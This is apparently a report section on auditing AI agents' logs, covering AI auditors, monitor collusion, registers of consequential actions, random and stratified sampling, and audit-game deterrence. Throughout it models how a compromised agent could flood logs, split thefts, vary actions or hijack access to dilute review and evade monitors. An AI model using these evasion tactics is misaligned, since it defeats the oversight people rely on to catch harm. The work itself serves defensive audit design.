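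The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on the question. For rare, serious events, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues suggest focusing on reducing misses, because people can check the few cases that the judge flags. This is good advice for auditors too, as long as the number of flagged cases stays small.

They also consider two objections to AI judges. The first is that someone must evaluate the judge, and then whatever evaluates the judge, which brings back the problem the judge was meant to solve. The second is that reading million-token traces several times is expensive. They reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed amount of text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model can be a poor agent but a competent judge. They add that evaluators need to run the full text through the judge only a few times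 while refining the criteria, and that reading a few logs closely is more useful than doing more test runs.

This reply is strong for an evaluator who chooses the question and controls the test, but weaker for an auditor facing log flooding, because a compromised agent can lengthen the log and the auditor may not know which behaviour to look for. Splitting the log into chunks can again fix the amount of text the AI auditor reads at a time, but the firm still has to decide what the auditor should look for.

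### Checking the AI auditor

A firm that reads the cases its AI auditor flags can find the auditor's false alarms but not its misses. To measure misses, the firm needs cases for which it already knows the right answer. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) identifies the lack of fully verifiable examples as a central difficulty in evaluating monitors.

Planted cases are more practical for AI auditors than for people. A firm can run thousands of them on a copy of the log without taking time or attention away from real entries. With 1,000 planted cases and a true sensitivity of 89%, the standard error of the estimated sensitivity is only about 1 percentage point. The firm can also plant the same action in short and long traces to measure how much the extra filler reduces detection. As with human auditors, though, the result applies only to harm that resembles the planted cases.

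Wijk and colleagues checked some of the AI's work against facts they could establish independently. Their analysis agents had built a method for estimating when each action took place, so the researchers compared its estimates for 20 actions with the true times, which they got from OpenAI. They also picked 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent search the traces for whoever wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 and the likely author of six more, which suggested that the set of traces was nearly complete. Similar checks on an earlier set of about 285 traces had shown that it contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, so even a careful reading of that set would have missed most of what happened.

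Asking another AI system to check the work is easier but less reliable. Xu had two leading models review an earlier version of the leak test, and both approved all 40 scenarios. A simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. A pattern that strong would arise by chance only about 3 times in 100,000. Correcting the pattern overturned three of Xu's findings.

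Two auditors based on the same model may also make the same mistakes or even cover for each other. The OpenAI researcher who described the company's monitoring acknowledged that collusion was a concern and said that several monitors, including older models, examine each run. This helps more when the models have different weaknesses. A firm can test for that by counting the planted cases that all of them miss.

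OpenAI's results show how hard it is to judge a monitor from ordinary use. IT Brief UK reports that no real conversation triggered the monitor's highest severity level in five months. There may have been no incidents that serious, or the monitor may have missed them. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported independently, but cases that employees notice are probably easier to detect than those an agent has tried to hide.

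### Too many findings to read

An AI auditor also produces text that someone has to read. The analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators searched all the traces for twelve kinds of behaviour, but did not have time to read much of the resulting analysis on large joint projects and team structures.

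The same thing could happen at the hypothetical firm. Suppose an AI auditor reads every entry, catches 89% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an ordinary day it raises about 50 false alarms and four or five real ones. If investigating an alarm takes the human auditor as long as reading five entries, she can investigate 100 a day and has time for all of them. After the flood there are about 500 false alarms, and she can investigate only about a fifth of the alarms. Even if she recognises every real alarm she investigates, the chance of catching a particular harmful action falls from 89% to about 18%.

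The flood has this effect without making the AI auditor less accurate. The example assumes that filler triggers false alarms as often as ordinary entries do, but very repetitive filler might trigger fewer. The firm could have the AI auditor judge only the 1,000 consequential actions, which would leave about one false alarm a day. The auditor would still need some surrounding entries for context.

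A short list of alarms is useful only if someone acts on it. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One was an alert from a cybersecurity monitoring tool on 27 June, about two weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

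## Designing records so that consequential actions stand out

Several of the calculations so far assume that the auditor can pick the 1,000 consequential actions out of the log before she starts reading. She can do this only if the log marks those actions reliably and the agent cannot influence the marking. One way to achieve this is to keep the complete log and add a register, a short separate record of only the consequential actions. File reads, searches and explanations never enter the register, so an agent cannot lengthen it by producing more of them.

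### Who writes the register

The system that carries out an action writes its register entry. The payment system records payments, the mail gateway records outgoing emails, and the authorization server records new permissions. An agent that must use the payment system to pay someone cannot keep the payment out of the register or choose how the entry describes it.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness, the program that runs the agent, wrote the record. They then added a hash chain to one harness and made that harness write false records in 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified all 28 records, because it shows only that nobody has changed a record since the harness wrote it.

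Records can also have gaps when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this or one similar reason left gaps in 19 of 28 runs, and the records did not show that anything was missing.

Dai and colleagues found these gaps by keeping a second record, outside the harness, of every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. In a test on 84 runs, with the rules set beforehand, comparing the two records revealed 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. The process log mattered most when the harness also gave the model false information. In 11 runs, the harness changed a failed test to a pass before the model received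 the result, so the message log contained the false pass, but the process log still showed the failure.

A second record of this kind does not stop a flood, because it holds every message and filler lengthens it as much as it lengthens the agent's log. A register is also outside the harness, but it holds far less.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design with a similarly short log. Its agents can only propose changes, which a supervising agent accepts or declines. Only the supervising agent writes to the log, with exactly one entry per decision, so reading files adds no entries. But the log includes refusals, so an agent could still lengthen it by deliberately making thousands of proposals that the supervisor will decline. Refusals can be useful evidence, so a firm that wants to keep them should list them separately from completed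 actions.

### What an entry contains

Every entry in the register has the same fields. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of security rules from the US standards agency, is a reasonable starting point for choosing them. Its rule AU-3 requires a record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces the catalogue's logging rules for companies that sell cloud services to the US government.

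A register also needs the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of a payment. Zhao points out that a September 2026 draft standard on agents' identities omits these details from its seven minimum fields. An auditor with only those fields would know that an agent sent an email but not where it went. An entry for a payment might look like this:

| Field | Example | Where the value comes from |
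|---|---|---|
| Class | Payment | The payment system's list of classes |
| Time | 14:02:11 | The payment system's clock |
| Agent | Agent 112, for the accounts team | The login the agent used |
| Effect | $4,800 to account 3301 | The payment as it went through |
| Outcome | Completed | The payment system |
| Approval | Permission 5531 | The authorization server |
| Links | Invoice 907, log entry 31,254 | The invoice system and the agent's log |

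Fixed fields also limit the length of each entry. If the agent can attach a note to a payment, the register can show the first 100 characters and link to the rest. Otherwise the agent could bury the recipient's account number under several pages of explanation.

An action's class depends on its effect. If money leaves the account, the action is a payment, even if the agent called it a connection test. This rule is easier to apply to a payment system, which does only a few things, than to a web browser, where one click may open a page and the next may submit an order. The firm can't make an outside website write to its register, so it has to infer a click's effect from what its own network gateway recorded.

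The register links to the agent's explanations in the complete log instead of including them, because a persuasive explanation can influence the auditor before she has seen the facts. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to answer questions about agents' runs and quote their evidence. All three overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of that evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds that a short summary can hide the point where the decisive action occurred, and that the agent that acted may have written the summary. It recommends separate views for developers, auditors and users, all linked to the same source record by a shared identifier for each action.

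Finally, the firm can group repeated entries in the complete log. *Ellipsis* (Bansal, Kandikuppa and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that did this for systems that repeat the same tasks, such as autopilots. The program first learned the normal sequences of operations, including how long each should take. When a later sequence matched, the program wrote one line in its place, and when anything deviated, it logged every step. This cut an autopilot's log by up to 93%. However, the program never stored the matching entries, so some details were permanently lost. A firm worried about compromised agents should store every entry and group them only in what the auditor sees.

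### The register during a flood

The hypothetical firm's register has 1,000 entries a day, and the 450,000 filler entries do not change that.

| | Before the flood | After the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the complete log | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Share of the complete log that 500 entries cover | 1% | 0.1% |
| Entries in the register | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of the register that 500 entries cover | 50% | 50% |

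If the auditor recognises 17% of the harmful actions she reads, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, she has an 8.5% chance of catching a particular one when she works from the register, compared with 0.017% if she picks entries at random from the whole flooded log. The register makes her 500 times as likely to catch it, but she will still probably miss it.

These figures hold only if she can judge an action from one entry, and often she can't. A payment of $4,800 may look normal until she opens the invoice. If she opened four linked entries for every action, she could review only 100 actions a day, and her coverage of the register would fall to 10%.

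Filler could also slow the auditor down, because an agent can run 10,000 searches between receiving a request and making a payment. The links should therefore lead straight to the few entries she needs, such as the request, the approval and the invoice, as well as any failed attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent's email fails a policy check, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. An auditor who saw only the final email could not tell whether the agent had corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

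### Harm that the register misses

The list of classes will probably leave out some harmful actions. For example, an agent could leak a password by typing it into a web search. The search is consequential because it sends data out of the firm, but registering every search would fill the register with routine searches that it is supposed to exclude. Registering only requests to unapproved websites would miss a password sent to an approved search engine. An agent can also do harm without taking any consequential action, such as by giving a manager a false summary that persuades her to make a bad payment.

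A firm can treat any unfamiliar kind of action as consequential until someone has classified it. NIST's rule AU-2 requires organisations to justify their choice of events to log and to review that choice periodically. These measures work well for new tools but do little about leaks through ordinary requests, so the auditor still has to read some of the complete log.

Another objection is that a series of actions may cause harm even when each looks minor. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agents' audit trails, treats the sequence as the unit of harm, including what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked and whom it consulted. Suppose an agent steals $4,800 in 40 payments of $120. Each entry looks unremarkable, but because the fields are fixed, a program can easily add up the payments to each account and show the auditor the total. This works when the actions share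 a recipient or some other field. It fails if the agent pays 40 different accounts, or if seeing how the steps fit together requires an understanding of the work.

An agent can also flood the register by taking real but harmless actions that count as consequential. If it made 9,000 unnecessary permission changes, the register would grow to 10,000 entries and the auditor's coverage would fall from 50% to 5%. This flood would be much easier to notice than one made of file reads, because each agent at this firm normally takes about five consequential actions a day. Listing permission changes separately would keep them from crowding out payments, and a cap on consequential actions would limit the damage further.

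A smaller flood is harder to deal with. An agent that takes 50 consequential actions instead of five barely changes the size of the register. But if the auditor reads two or three actions from each agent, the share of this agent's actions that she reads falls from about 50% to 5%. Some honest agents will also have busy days, so she cannot tell from the count alone whether anything is wrong.

Grouping can also merge a harmful entry with harmless ones, as when one of 20,000 searches of a shared folder opens the payroll file. The safest rule is to group entries only when every field that affects the outcome is identical, and to show how many there are and when they occurred. An agent could prevent grouping by varying each search slightly, but it would gain little, because the auditor can find the payments in the register without reading the searches. The firm can therefore be strict about grouping.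 Even identical entries in the register need care, because 200 identical payments may be harmful when one would have been fine.

### Completeness and readability

Most advice encourages firms to log more. International guidance from July 2026 recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. A rejected plan can be important evidence, for example if an agent considered paying a fake supplier before deciding against it. But an agent can write any number of plans it never intends to follow, so they are easy filler. The guidance covers readability separately, as the question of whether people can understand what an agent did, and recommends that firms alert users to consequential decisions as they happen.

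A firm that keeps a register alongside its complete log has both a full record and a readable one. The register needs little storage, since it holds only 2% as many entries as the hypothetical firm's normal log. Most of the cost comes from getting every payment system, mail gateway and database to write entries in the same format. Zhao also advises keeping only the fields an auditor needs in such a record, and limiting who can see it, because it may contain personal data.

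Public descriptions of agents suggest that recording actions has received more attention than intervening in them or checking their results. *When Agents Act Unwatched* reviewed 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what agents did, but only six clearly showed where someone could step in before an action took effect, and only four described an independent check of the result. The sample favoured detailed sources, so it does not show how common these controls are in practice.

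### Deciding what to check first

An auditor can also read less by deciding exactly what she wants to establish before she opens the log. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable if it specifies four things in advance: the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain those records.

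The claim in Zhao's earlier example, that a person approves every external email, is too vague to check. Zhao narrows it: for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a person had approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. The auditor compares the agent's log with the records of the mail gateway and the authorization server. There are three possible verdicts:

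- **Contradicted:** at least one email had no such permission, and the server's record is complete enough to show this.
- **Supported:** the records captured every email that the claim covers, and each one complied.
- **Undecidable:** a record that the auditor needs is missing, and she reports which one.

Zhao proves that the agent's log alone can never support such a claim. Suppose the agent sends emails A and B with permission and email C without it, but leaves C out of its log. The log is identical to the one it would have written if it had never sent C. The claim is false if the agent sent C and true if it didn't, so no rule based only on this log can reliably distinguish the two cases.

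Filler has little effect here, as with other rules that a program can check, because the gateway's list of emails stays the same however many files the agent reads. But the check covers only what the auditor chose to test, and an email with a valid permission may still disclose something it should not. Zhao has not tested the method on real agents.

### Whether any rule requires a readable log

NIST's rule AU-6 requires organisations to review their audit records for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity. In the text that FedRAMP reproduces, each organisation decides how often to review them and which signs to look for. The organisation must adjust the level of review when credible information points to a change in risk, but the rule sets no minimum for how much of the log anyone has to read. The hypothetical firm would probably comply if its auditor read 500 entries a day both before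 and after the flood.

AU-7 comes closer to requiring a readable log. An organisation must have a tool that can condense its records and produce reports on request, without altering the original content or the order of events. NIST's explanation, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AU-7 Audit Record Reduction And Report Generation*, describes the resulting summary as "more meaningful to analysts". An additional provision requires that people be able to sort and search the records by chosen fields. A register would fit these rules well. But AU-7 applies only at NIST's moderate and high security levels, and it doesn't require that the tool's reports be short enough for anyone to read. A firm could condense 500,000 entries into a 5,000-line report and still leave its auditor with ten times what she can read in the time available.

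The recording duty in Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers events that help people identify risks, monitor a system after its release and oversee its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The article does not limit a log's length or require that anyone be able to read it within a given time.

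Zhao summarises Article 14, on human oversight, as requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), and stop the system or override its output. One could argue that this requires readable records, since a person can hardly override a harmful action she has no realistic chance of finding. But that is an inference from the article's purpose, and a firm might answer that its overseers understand the system well enough without reading its logs. Article 14 applies from the same dates as Article 12, December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. Many agents will fall outside both articles because their work is not high-risk.

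None of these rules therefore explicitly requires that an auditor be able to read the log in practice. A regulator could add one that does by making firms report the share of their agents' consequential actions that someone examined. The hypothetical firm would have to report 50%, and an agent could not change that figure by reading more files.

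## Auditing a random sample

Even with a register, the hypothetical firm's auditor has time to read at most half of the day's 1,000 consequential actions. If she always reads the largest or the latest ones, an agent can learn to hide harmful actions among those she skips. If she chooses at random, the agent can't predict which actions she will read, and she can calculate her chance of reading a harmful one. Random checks may also deter some violations, although this is less certain for an AI agent than for a person.

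### The chance of reading a harmful entry

Suppose a log of $N$ entries contains $k$ harmful ones, and an auditor picks $n$ different entries at random. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ possible samples, all equally likely, and $\binom{N-k}{n}$ of them contain no harmful entry. Her chance of reading at least one harmful entry is therefore

$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} = 1-\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{N-n-i}{N-i}$$

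This is the hypergeometric formula. The product takes the harmful entries one at a time. The first escapes with probability $(N-n)/N$, the second then escapes with probability $(N-n-1)/(N-1)$, and so on. When $k$ is small compared with $N$, these factors are almost equal, which gives a simpler approximation:

$$P \approx 1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^k$$

*On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, is about how many precincts election officials should recount by hand. It shows that the true chance is never lower than this approximation.

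If an auditor reads 500 of 50,000 entries at random, and five of the entries record harmful actions, the chance of reading at least one of the five is $1-0.99^5$, or 4.9%. After the flood there are 500,000 entries, and the chance falls to 0.5%. These figures are about five times the earlier 1% and 0.1% chances of reading one particular harmful action. Reading any one of the five may be enough, because an auditor who finds it can then read everything else that agent did.

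Both figures assume that she recognises every harmful entry she reads. If her sensitivity is $s$, her chance of catching at least one is roughly

$$1-\left(1-\frac{s\,n}{N}\right)^k$$

At a sensitivity of 17%, the 4.9% falls to 0.85%. Financial auditors make the same distinction. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021), the Australian version of an international standard, defines sampling risk as the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion because the auditor tested only some of the items. Non-sampling risk covers every other cause, including failure to recognise an error. A larger sample reduces only the sampling risk.

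### How many entries she would need to read

To have a chance $C$ of reading at least one harmful entry, the auditor needs a sample of about

$$n \approx \left(N-\frac{k-1}{2}\right)\left(1-(1-C)^{1/k}\right)$$

Aslam and colleagues prove that this formula, rounded up, always gives a large enough sample, and that for values of $C$ up to 99.75% the sample is at most three items larger than necessary. Before the flood, the firm's auditor would have to read about 22,500 of the 50,000 entries for a 95% chance, which would take her 45 days. After the flood, she would have to read about 225,000.

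A sample of 500 has a 95% chance of including a harmful entry only if the normal log contains about 300 of them, or the flooded log about 3,000. Aslam and colleagues criticise fixed rules such as "sample at a 1% rate" because 1% is often too little when the bad items are few. Unlike a fixed number of reads, a 1% rule would keep the chance of including a harmful entry at 4.9% after the flood, because the firm would have to read 5,000 entries. But the agent could then control how much the firm spends on review by adding entries to the log.

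This is consistent with financial auditing, where the size of a large population has a "negligible effect" on the sample needed, according to AUASB, if the share of errors stays constant. If 1% of items are wrong, an auditor needs to read about 300 for a 95% chance of finding an error, whether there are 100,000 items or 10 million. This follows from the "rule of three", which calls for a sample large enough to contain three bad items on average. Aslam and colleagues compare it to well-mixed sand, where a handful is enough to find a black grain whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach. That works as long as the share of black grains is the same. When a flood of harmless entries makes a log ten times as long, the number of harmful entries stays at five, so their share falls tenfold and the sample has to grow tenfold.

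### Sampling consequential actions separately

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the entries into classes, or strata, and samples each at its own rate. Suppose she spends 400 of her 500 reads on the 1,000 consequential actions and the other 100 on the remaining 49,000 entries. Her chance of reading at least one of the five harmful actions is

$$1-(1-0.4)^5 \approx 92\%$$

The 450,000 filler entries do not change this figure because they all fall outside the stratum, where they reduce her coverage from 0.2% to 0.02%. She will rarely find anything in those 100 reads, but without them she would have no chance of discovering a harmful action wrongly left out of the stratum.

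An agent can flood the stratum itself, as it can the register. If the firm has no cap and the agent adds 9,000 harmless consequential actions, the auditor reads 400 of 10,000, and her chance drops to about 18%. The next table applies the sensitivities that Anthropic measured early in a session (17%) and after 50 or more prompts (5%).

| Sample | Reads a harmful action | Catches one at 17% sensitivity | Catches one at 5% sensitivity |
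|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 50,000 log entries | 4.9% | 0.85% | 0.25% |
| 500 of 500,000, after the flood | 0.5% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| 400 of 1,000 consequential actions | 92% | 30% | 10% |
| 400 of 10,000, after a flood of the stratum | 18% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

Stratifying helps far more than any realistic increase in reading.

Some actions may be too important to leave to chance. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the US regulator of company audits, tells auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk, and to sample the rest in groups of similar items. The firm's auditor could read in full the 50 actions that could do the most damage, the largest payments and most powerful new permissions, then sample 350 of the other 950. If all five harmful actions were among those 950, her chance of reading at least one would still be about 90%. That is two percentage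 points lower than if she chose all 400 actions at random, but she would be sure to read the 50 most dangerous ones.

### Entries, sessions or agents

An auditor who samples single entries sees each one without its context. She could instead sample whole sessions, each containing the trace of one run, or sample agents and read everything they logged that day. If each of the firm's agents writes its 250 daily entries in ten sessions of 25, 500 reads cover 20 sessions or two agents. She reads 0.05 harmful actions on average with any of the three methods, but her chance of reading at least one is 4.9% if she samples single entries and 1% if she samples agents, because all five harmful actions belong to one agent. For sessions, the chance is between the two, depending on how the agent spread its actions across them.

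AUASB advises against sampling blocks of neighbouring items for a similar reason. Items in a sequence tend to resemble each other, so an auditor learns little about the rest from one block. But in an agent's log, unlike a list of invoices, the entries around a harmful one may explain it. If the auditor always recognised an agent's harm when she read its whole day, her chance of catching it would be 1%. If she read single entries with a sensitivity of 17%, her chance would be 0.85%, so the added context roughly makes up for the less spread-out sample.

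She can get both by sampling single actions from the register and opening the linked entries, although the extra reading uses up her budget. She also has to decide how to spread the sample across agents. The table shows her chance of reading at least one harmful action for four ways of picking about 400 actions from the register. In the example, the compromised agent's only consequential actions are five harmful ones, unless it adds harmless ones.

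| How she picks | Ordinary day | Agent adds 45 harmless actions | Agent adds 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 at random from the whole register | 92% | 91% | 18% |
| Two at random from each of the 200 agents | 100% | 19% | 0.1% |
| One from each agent, then 200 at random from the rest | 100% | 77% | 10% |
| Every action by 80 random agents | 40% | 40% | Cannot finish if she picks this agent |

Sampling two actions from each agent looks perfect on an ordinary day but fails against a small flood, while sampling from the whole register fails only against a large one. The mixed plan is a reasonable compromise for a firm that also monitors the daily number of consequential actions.

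### Weighting by value

Financial auditors often sample dollars instead of transactions. In monetary unit sampling, which AUASB describes as a form of value-weighted selection, the auditor picks individual dollars and examines the payments that contain them. Larger payments are more likely to come up. If payments total $V$ and an agent has stolen $v$, then $m$ independent random picks hit a stolen dollar with probability

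$$1-\left(1-\frac{v}{V}\right)^m$$

Suppose 600 of the firm's consequential actions are payments totalling $1.2 million, and one of them is a theft of $4,800. With 200 random picks weighted by value, the auditor has a 55% chance of selecting the theft, compared with 33% if she samples 200 payments without regard to value. If the theft is split into 40 payments of $120, her chance of selecting at least one of them is still 55%, because the total stolen is the same.

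Value weighting also resists flooding. If the agent adds 9,000 harmless payments of $1 each, the total rises by less than 1%, and the auditor's chance of selecting the single large theft falls only from 55.1% to 54.9%. With unweighted sampling it would fall from 33% to about 2%. An agent has to move a lot of money to dilute a value-weighted sample, but it might do this by transferring the same funds back and forth between the firm's own accounts, so the firm should put such transfers in a separate stratum.

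The method has two weaknesses. A single theft of $120 has only a 2% chance of selection, and many harmful actions, such as granting an outsider access to the customer database, move no money. The firm could assign each kind of permission a notional value, but the sample would then be only as good as those guesses. Value weighting works best for payments, with a separate random sample of everything else.

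### When and how to draw the sample

All these calculations assume that the agent cannot predict which entries the auditor will read. A sample can look random without meeting that condition. In systematic selection, the auditor picks a starting point and then reads, for example, every hundredth entry. AUASB warns that this method fails if the items follow a pattern with the same interval. An agent that knew the starting point could deliberately create such a pattern, because it can add entries at any time. Haphazard selection, in which a person picks entries without following a set method, is not suitable for statistical sampling, and people's habits are also easy to learn.

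Election officials have a good procedure for choosing a random sample. Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes a public meeting at which 20 rolls of ten-sided dice produced a 20-digit seed. A program uses the seed to generate the list of ballots to check. Anyone with the seed and the program can reproduce the list and confirm that officials didn't choose convenient ballots. But anyone who knew the seed early could work out which ballots were safe to alter. According to Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025), the meeting takes place on the 13th day after Election Day, when voting is over.

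A firm can close the day's log, store the latest hash outside the system, and only then draw the seed for its random sample from a source that no agent can read or influence. If it drew the sample earlier, an agent that saw the sample could avoid the selected entries, and anything the agent did after the draw could not be selected.

The disadvantage is delay, since an auditor who waits for the end of the day may not learn of a morning theft until evening. To shorten the delay, the firm can close the log every hour. The auditor would then read 17 of about 42 consequential actions each hour, which keeps her coverage at about 40%.

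### The audit game

Random checks can also work by discouraging violations, as ticket inspections do on trains. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, modelled this for organisations such as hospitals, whose employees may look at patients' records without a good reason. The auditor, whom they call the defender, has a set of targets and can inspect only one. She first commits to a probability $p_i$ of inspecting each target $t_i$ and to a penalty $x$ for anyone she catches. The adversary learns these numbers and then attacks whichever target pays best. An attack on $t_i$ is worth

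$$p_i\,\bigl(U^a_i-x\bigr)+(1-p_i)\,U^u_i$$

to him on average, where $U^a_i$ is what he gains if she inspects the target, before any penalty, and $U^u_i$ is what he gains if she does not. The model can include the option of attacking nothing, which is worth zero. A violation does not pay when the expression above is zero or less, which means

$$p_i \ge \frac{U^u_i}{U^u_i-U^a_i+x}$$

Suppose an employee could gain $4,800 from a false payment or $1,200 from selling a customer list, and would keep nothing if caught. If the penalty is $4,800, the defender has to inspect payments with a probability of at least 50% and customer lists with a probability of at least 20% to deter both violations. These add up to 70%, so one inspection is enough. If the penalty is only $1,200, the thresholds rise to 80% and 50%. These add up to 130%, so one inspection can't deter both, and at least one violation will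 be worth the risk.

In the model, high penalties make a workplace less productive because people fear punishment, so the defender has to choose the penalty and the audit probabilities together. Blocki and colleagues show that this optimisation problem is hard because each probability multiplies the penalty, and that searching for the best penalty by narrowing a range can give the wrong answer. Their algorithm finds, in a reasonable time, a solution as close to the best one as the defender wants.

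The model suits log auditing in that it assumes the adversary knows the inspection probabilities, so the firm's security does not depend on keeping its policy secret. The firm can announce that it reads 40% of consequential actions, as long as nobody can predict which ones.

The fit is worse in another respect, because the model takes for granted that an inspection reveals the violation. For a log auditor, $p$ has to be coverage times sensitivity. If the thief keeps nothing when caught, the penalty needed to deter a gain of $g$ is

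$$x \ge g\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If a perfect auditor reads 40% of consequential actions, deterring a $4,800 theft requires a penalty of $7,200. At 17% sensitivity, the detection probability $p$ falls to 6.8% and the required penalty rises to about $65,800.

The adversary in the model also cannot change $p$, whereas an agent that floods the log lowers it. With the penalty at $65,800, the theft has an expected value of about zero. If the agent first adds 9,000 harmless consequential actions, $p$ falls to 0.68% and the theft's expected value rises to about $4,320. A penalty large enough to deter an agent from stealing without flooding may therefore just give it a reason to flood the log first. To prevent this, the firm has to commit to reading a fixed share of the actions instead of a fixed number, or keep the agent from adding so many.

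### Several auditors and many violators

Most organisations have more than one auditor, and not every auditor can check everything. A manager may inspect only the people who report to her, or one specialist may handle finance and another privacy. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extended the model to such cases. If only two auditors can check a group of targets, the inspection probabilities in that group cannot total more than two. At the hypothetical firm, a flood of permission changes could overwhelm a security specialist while a finance specialist had time to spare but lacked the knowledge to help.

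The extension also allows a different penalty for each target. It is easier to solve when the organisation groups similar targets, such as celebrities' medical records, and treats all targets in a group the same way. When the targets were not grouped, a test with 200 targets and 100 inspections took 81 minutes to solve with the improved method and 234 minutes without it. A firm with 1,000 consequential actions a day would therefore do better to set one inspection rate for each class of action.

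*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) considers many potential violators at once. Its agents are people rather than AI systems, such as applicants who may understate their savings to receive benefits. The auditor announces how often she will check each kind of claim, and the applicants then choose the response that is worst for her among the responses that serve their own interests.

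In their simplest example, an honest low claim yields 1 and a false high claim yields 2, with a penalty of 4 if an audit exposes it. If the auditor checks each claim with probability $p$, lying yields $2-4p$ on average, which exceeds the honest payoff only when $p$ is below one quarter. Below that rate, everyone who can gain by lying does so, and above it nobody does. At exactly one quarter, applicants are indifferent, so the auditor has to assume they will lie. Her payoff is then 0.25, but it is close to 1.875 just above that rate, so she should audit slightly more than one quarter of claims.

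The number of audits the auditor needs grows with the number of claims. She must be able to carry out more than 250 audits for 1,000 applicants and more than 2,500 for 10,000. Doubling the penalty would halve both numbers. Das and colleagues also find that, under a condition on how penalties rise with payments, an auditor who pays for each check gains nothing by waiting to see the claims before she sets her audit rates. The number of applicants in their model is fixed, but a firm whose agents can multiply their own actions would have to respond to the volume.

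Real people vary in how much they fear a penalty, so the change at the threshold would be more gradual than in the example. The model also assumes that an audit always reveals a lie, and Das and colleagues leave imperfect audits for future work. Log auditors would benefit most from that work because their sensitivity may be well below one half.

### What a penalty means for an AI agent

Neither model was designed for AI agents. A firm cannot fine an agent or threaten it with prison, but it can shut the agent down, revoke its access, reverse its actions or retrain the model behind it. Each measure deters the agent only if the agent has an aim the measure would frustrate, knows roughly how likely it is to be caught, and takes that into account when it acts.

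An agent with a long-term aim may meet these conditions. If it needs months of access to the firm's systems, losing that access would set it back, so it may avoid small violations that could expose it. But an agent that only wants to send one file to an outside address loses nothing when the firm shuts it down the next day. Many agents also stop after an hour anyway, so a later shutdown takes nothing from them unless they care about later runs of the same model.

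Retraining is better understood as correction than as punishment, because it can change the model's behavior whether or not the threat of it deters the model. But if the firm trains only on violations that auditors caught, the model might learn to avoid those and keep committing the ones they missed.

An outside hijacker has even less to fear. The log identifies the agent, which the hijacker can abandon, but may not record who sent the malicious instructions. The penalty is then little more than the cost of hijacking another agent. If hijacking an agent costs $200 and the theft is worth $4,800, the firm would have to catch 96% of attempts to make them unprofitable. The firm may recover a stolen payment, but a hijacker who has copied a customer list keeps it even when the auditor finds the entry. Stealing the list is therefore profitable at any inspection rate unless the penalty exceeds the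 list's value.

Deterrence is more plausible for the people who use or deploy an agent than for the agent itself. An employee who deliberately uses an agent to steal has a job and a reputation to lose, like the hospital employee in the original model. The prospect of an audit may also make the people who deploy agents more careful about the access they grant, as Amazon's Brandwine hopes. A firm can therefore expect some deterrence from random checks, but should not count on it when deciding how much of an agent's log to read.

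### Detection over time and estimates of harm

Random sampling is useful even if it does not deter compromised agents, because an auditor who catches one can stop it from doing more harm. If an agent takes five harmful actions a day, and the auditor reads 400 of the day's 1,000 consequential actions and recognizes 17% of the harmful ones she reads, she will catch it after 3.4 days on average. If the agent also floods the stratum with 9,000 extra actions a day, she will need about 30 days, and the agent will have taken about 150 harmful actions instead of 17. Sampling is much weaker against an agent that needs to do harm only once.

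A random sample also lets an auditor estimate how common violations are. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. Since she checked a twentieth of the items, she estimates a total of $60,000. If the firm's auditor finds two harmful actions among 400 of the day's 1,000 actions, her estimate for the day is five. But if she recognises only 17% of the harmful actions she reads, the estimate should be about 29. She needs planted test cases to measure that percentage, or she will report far too little harm.

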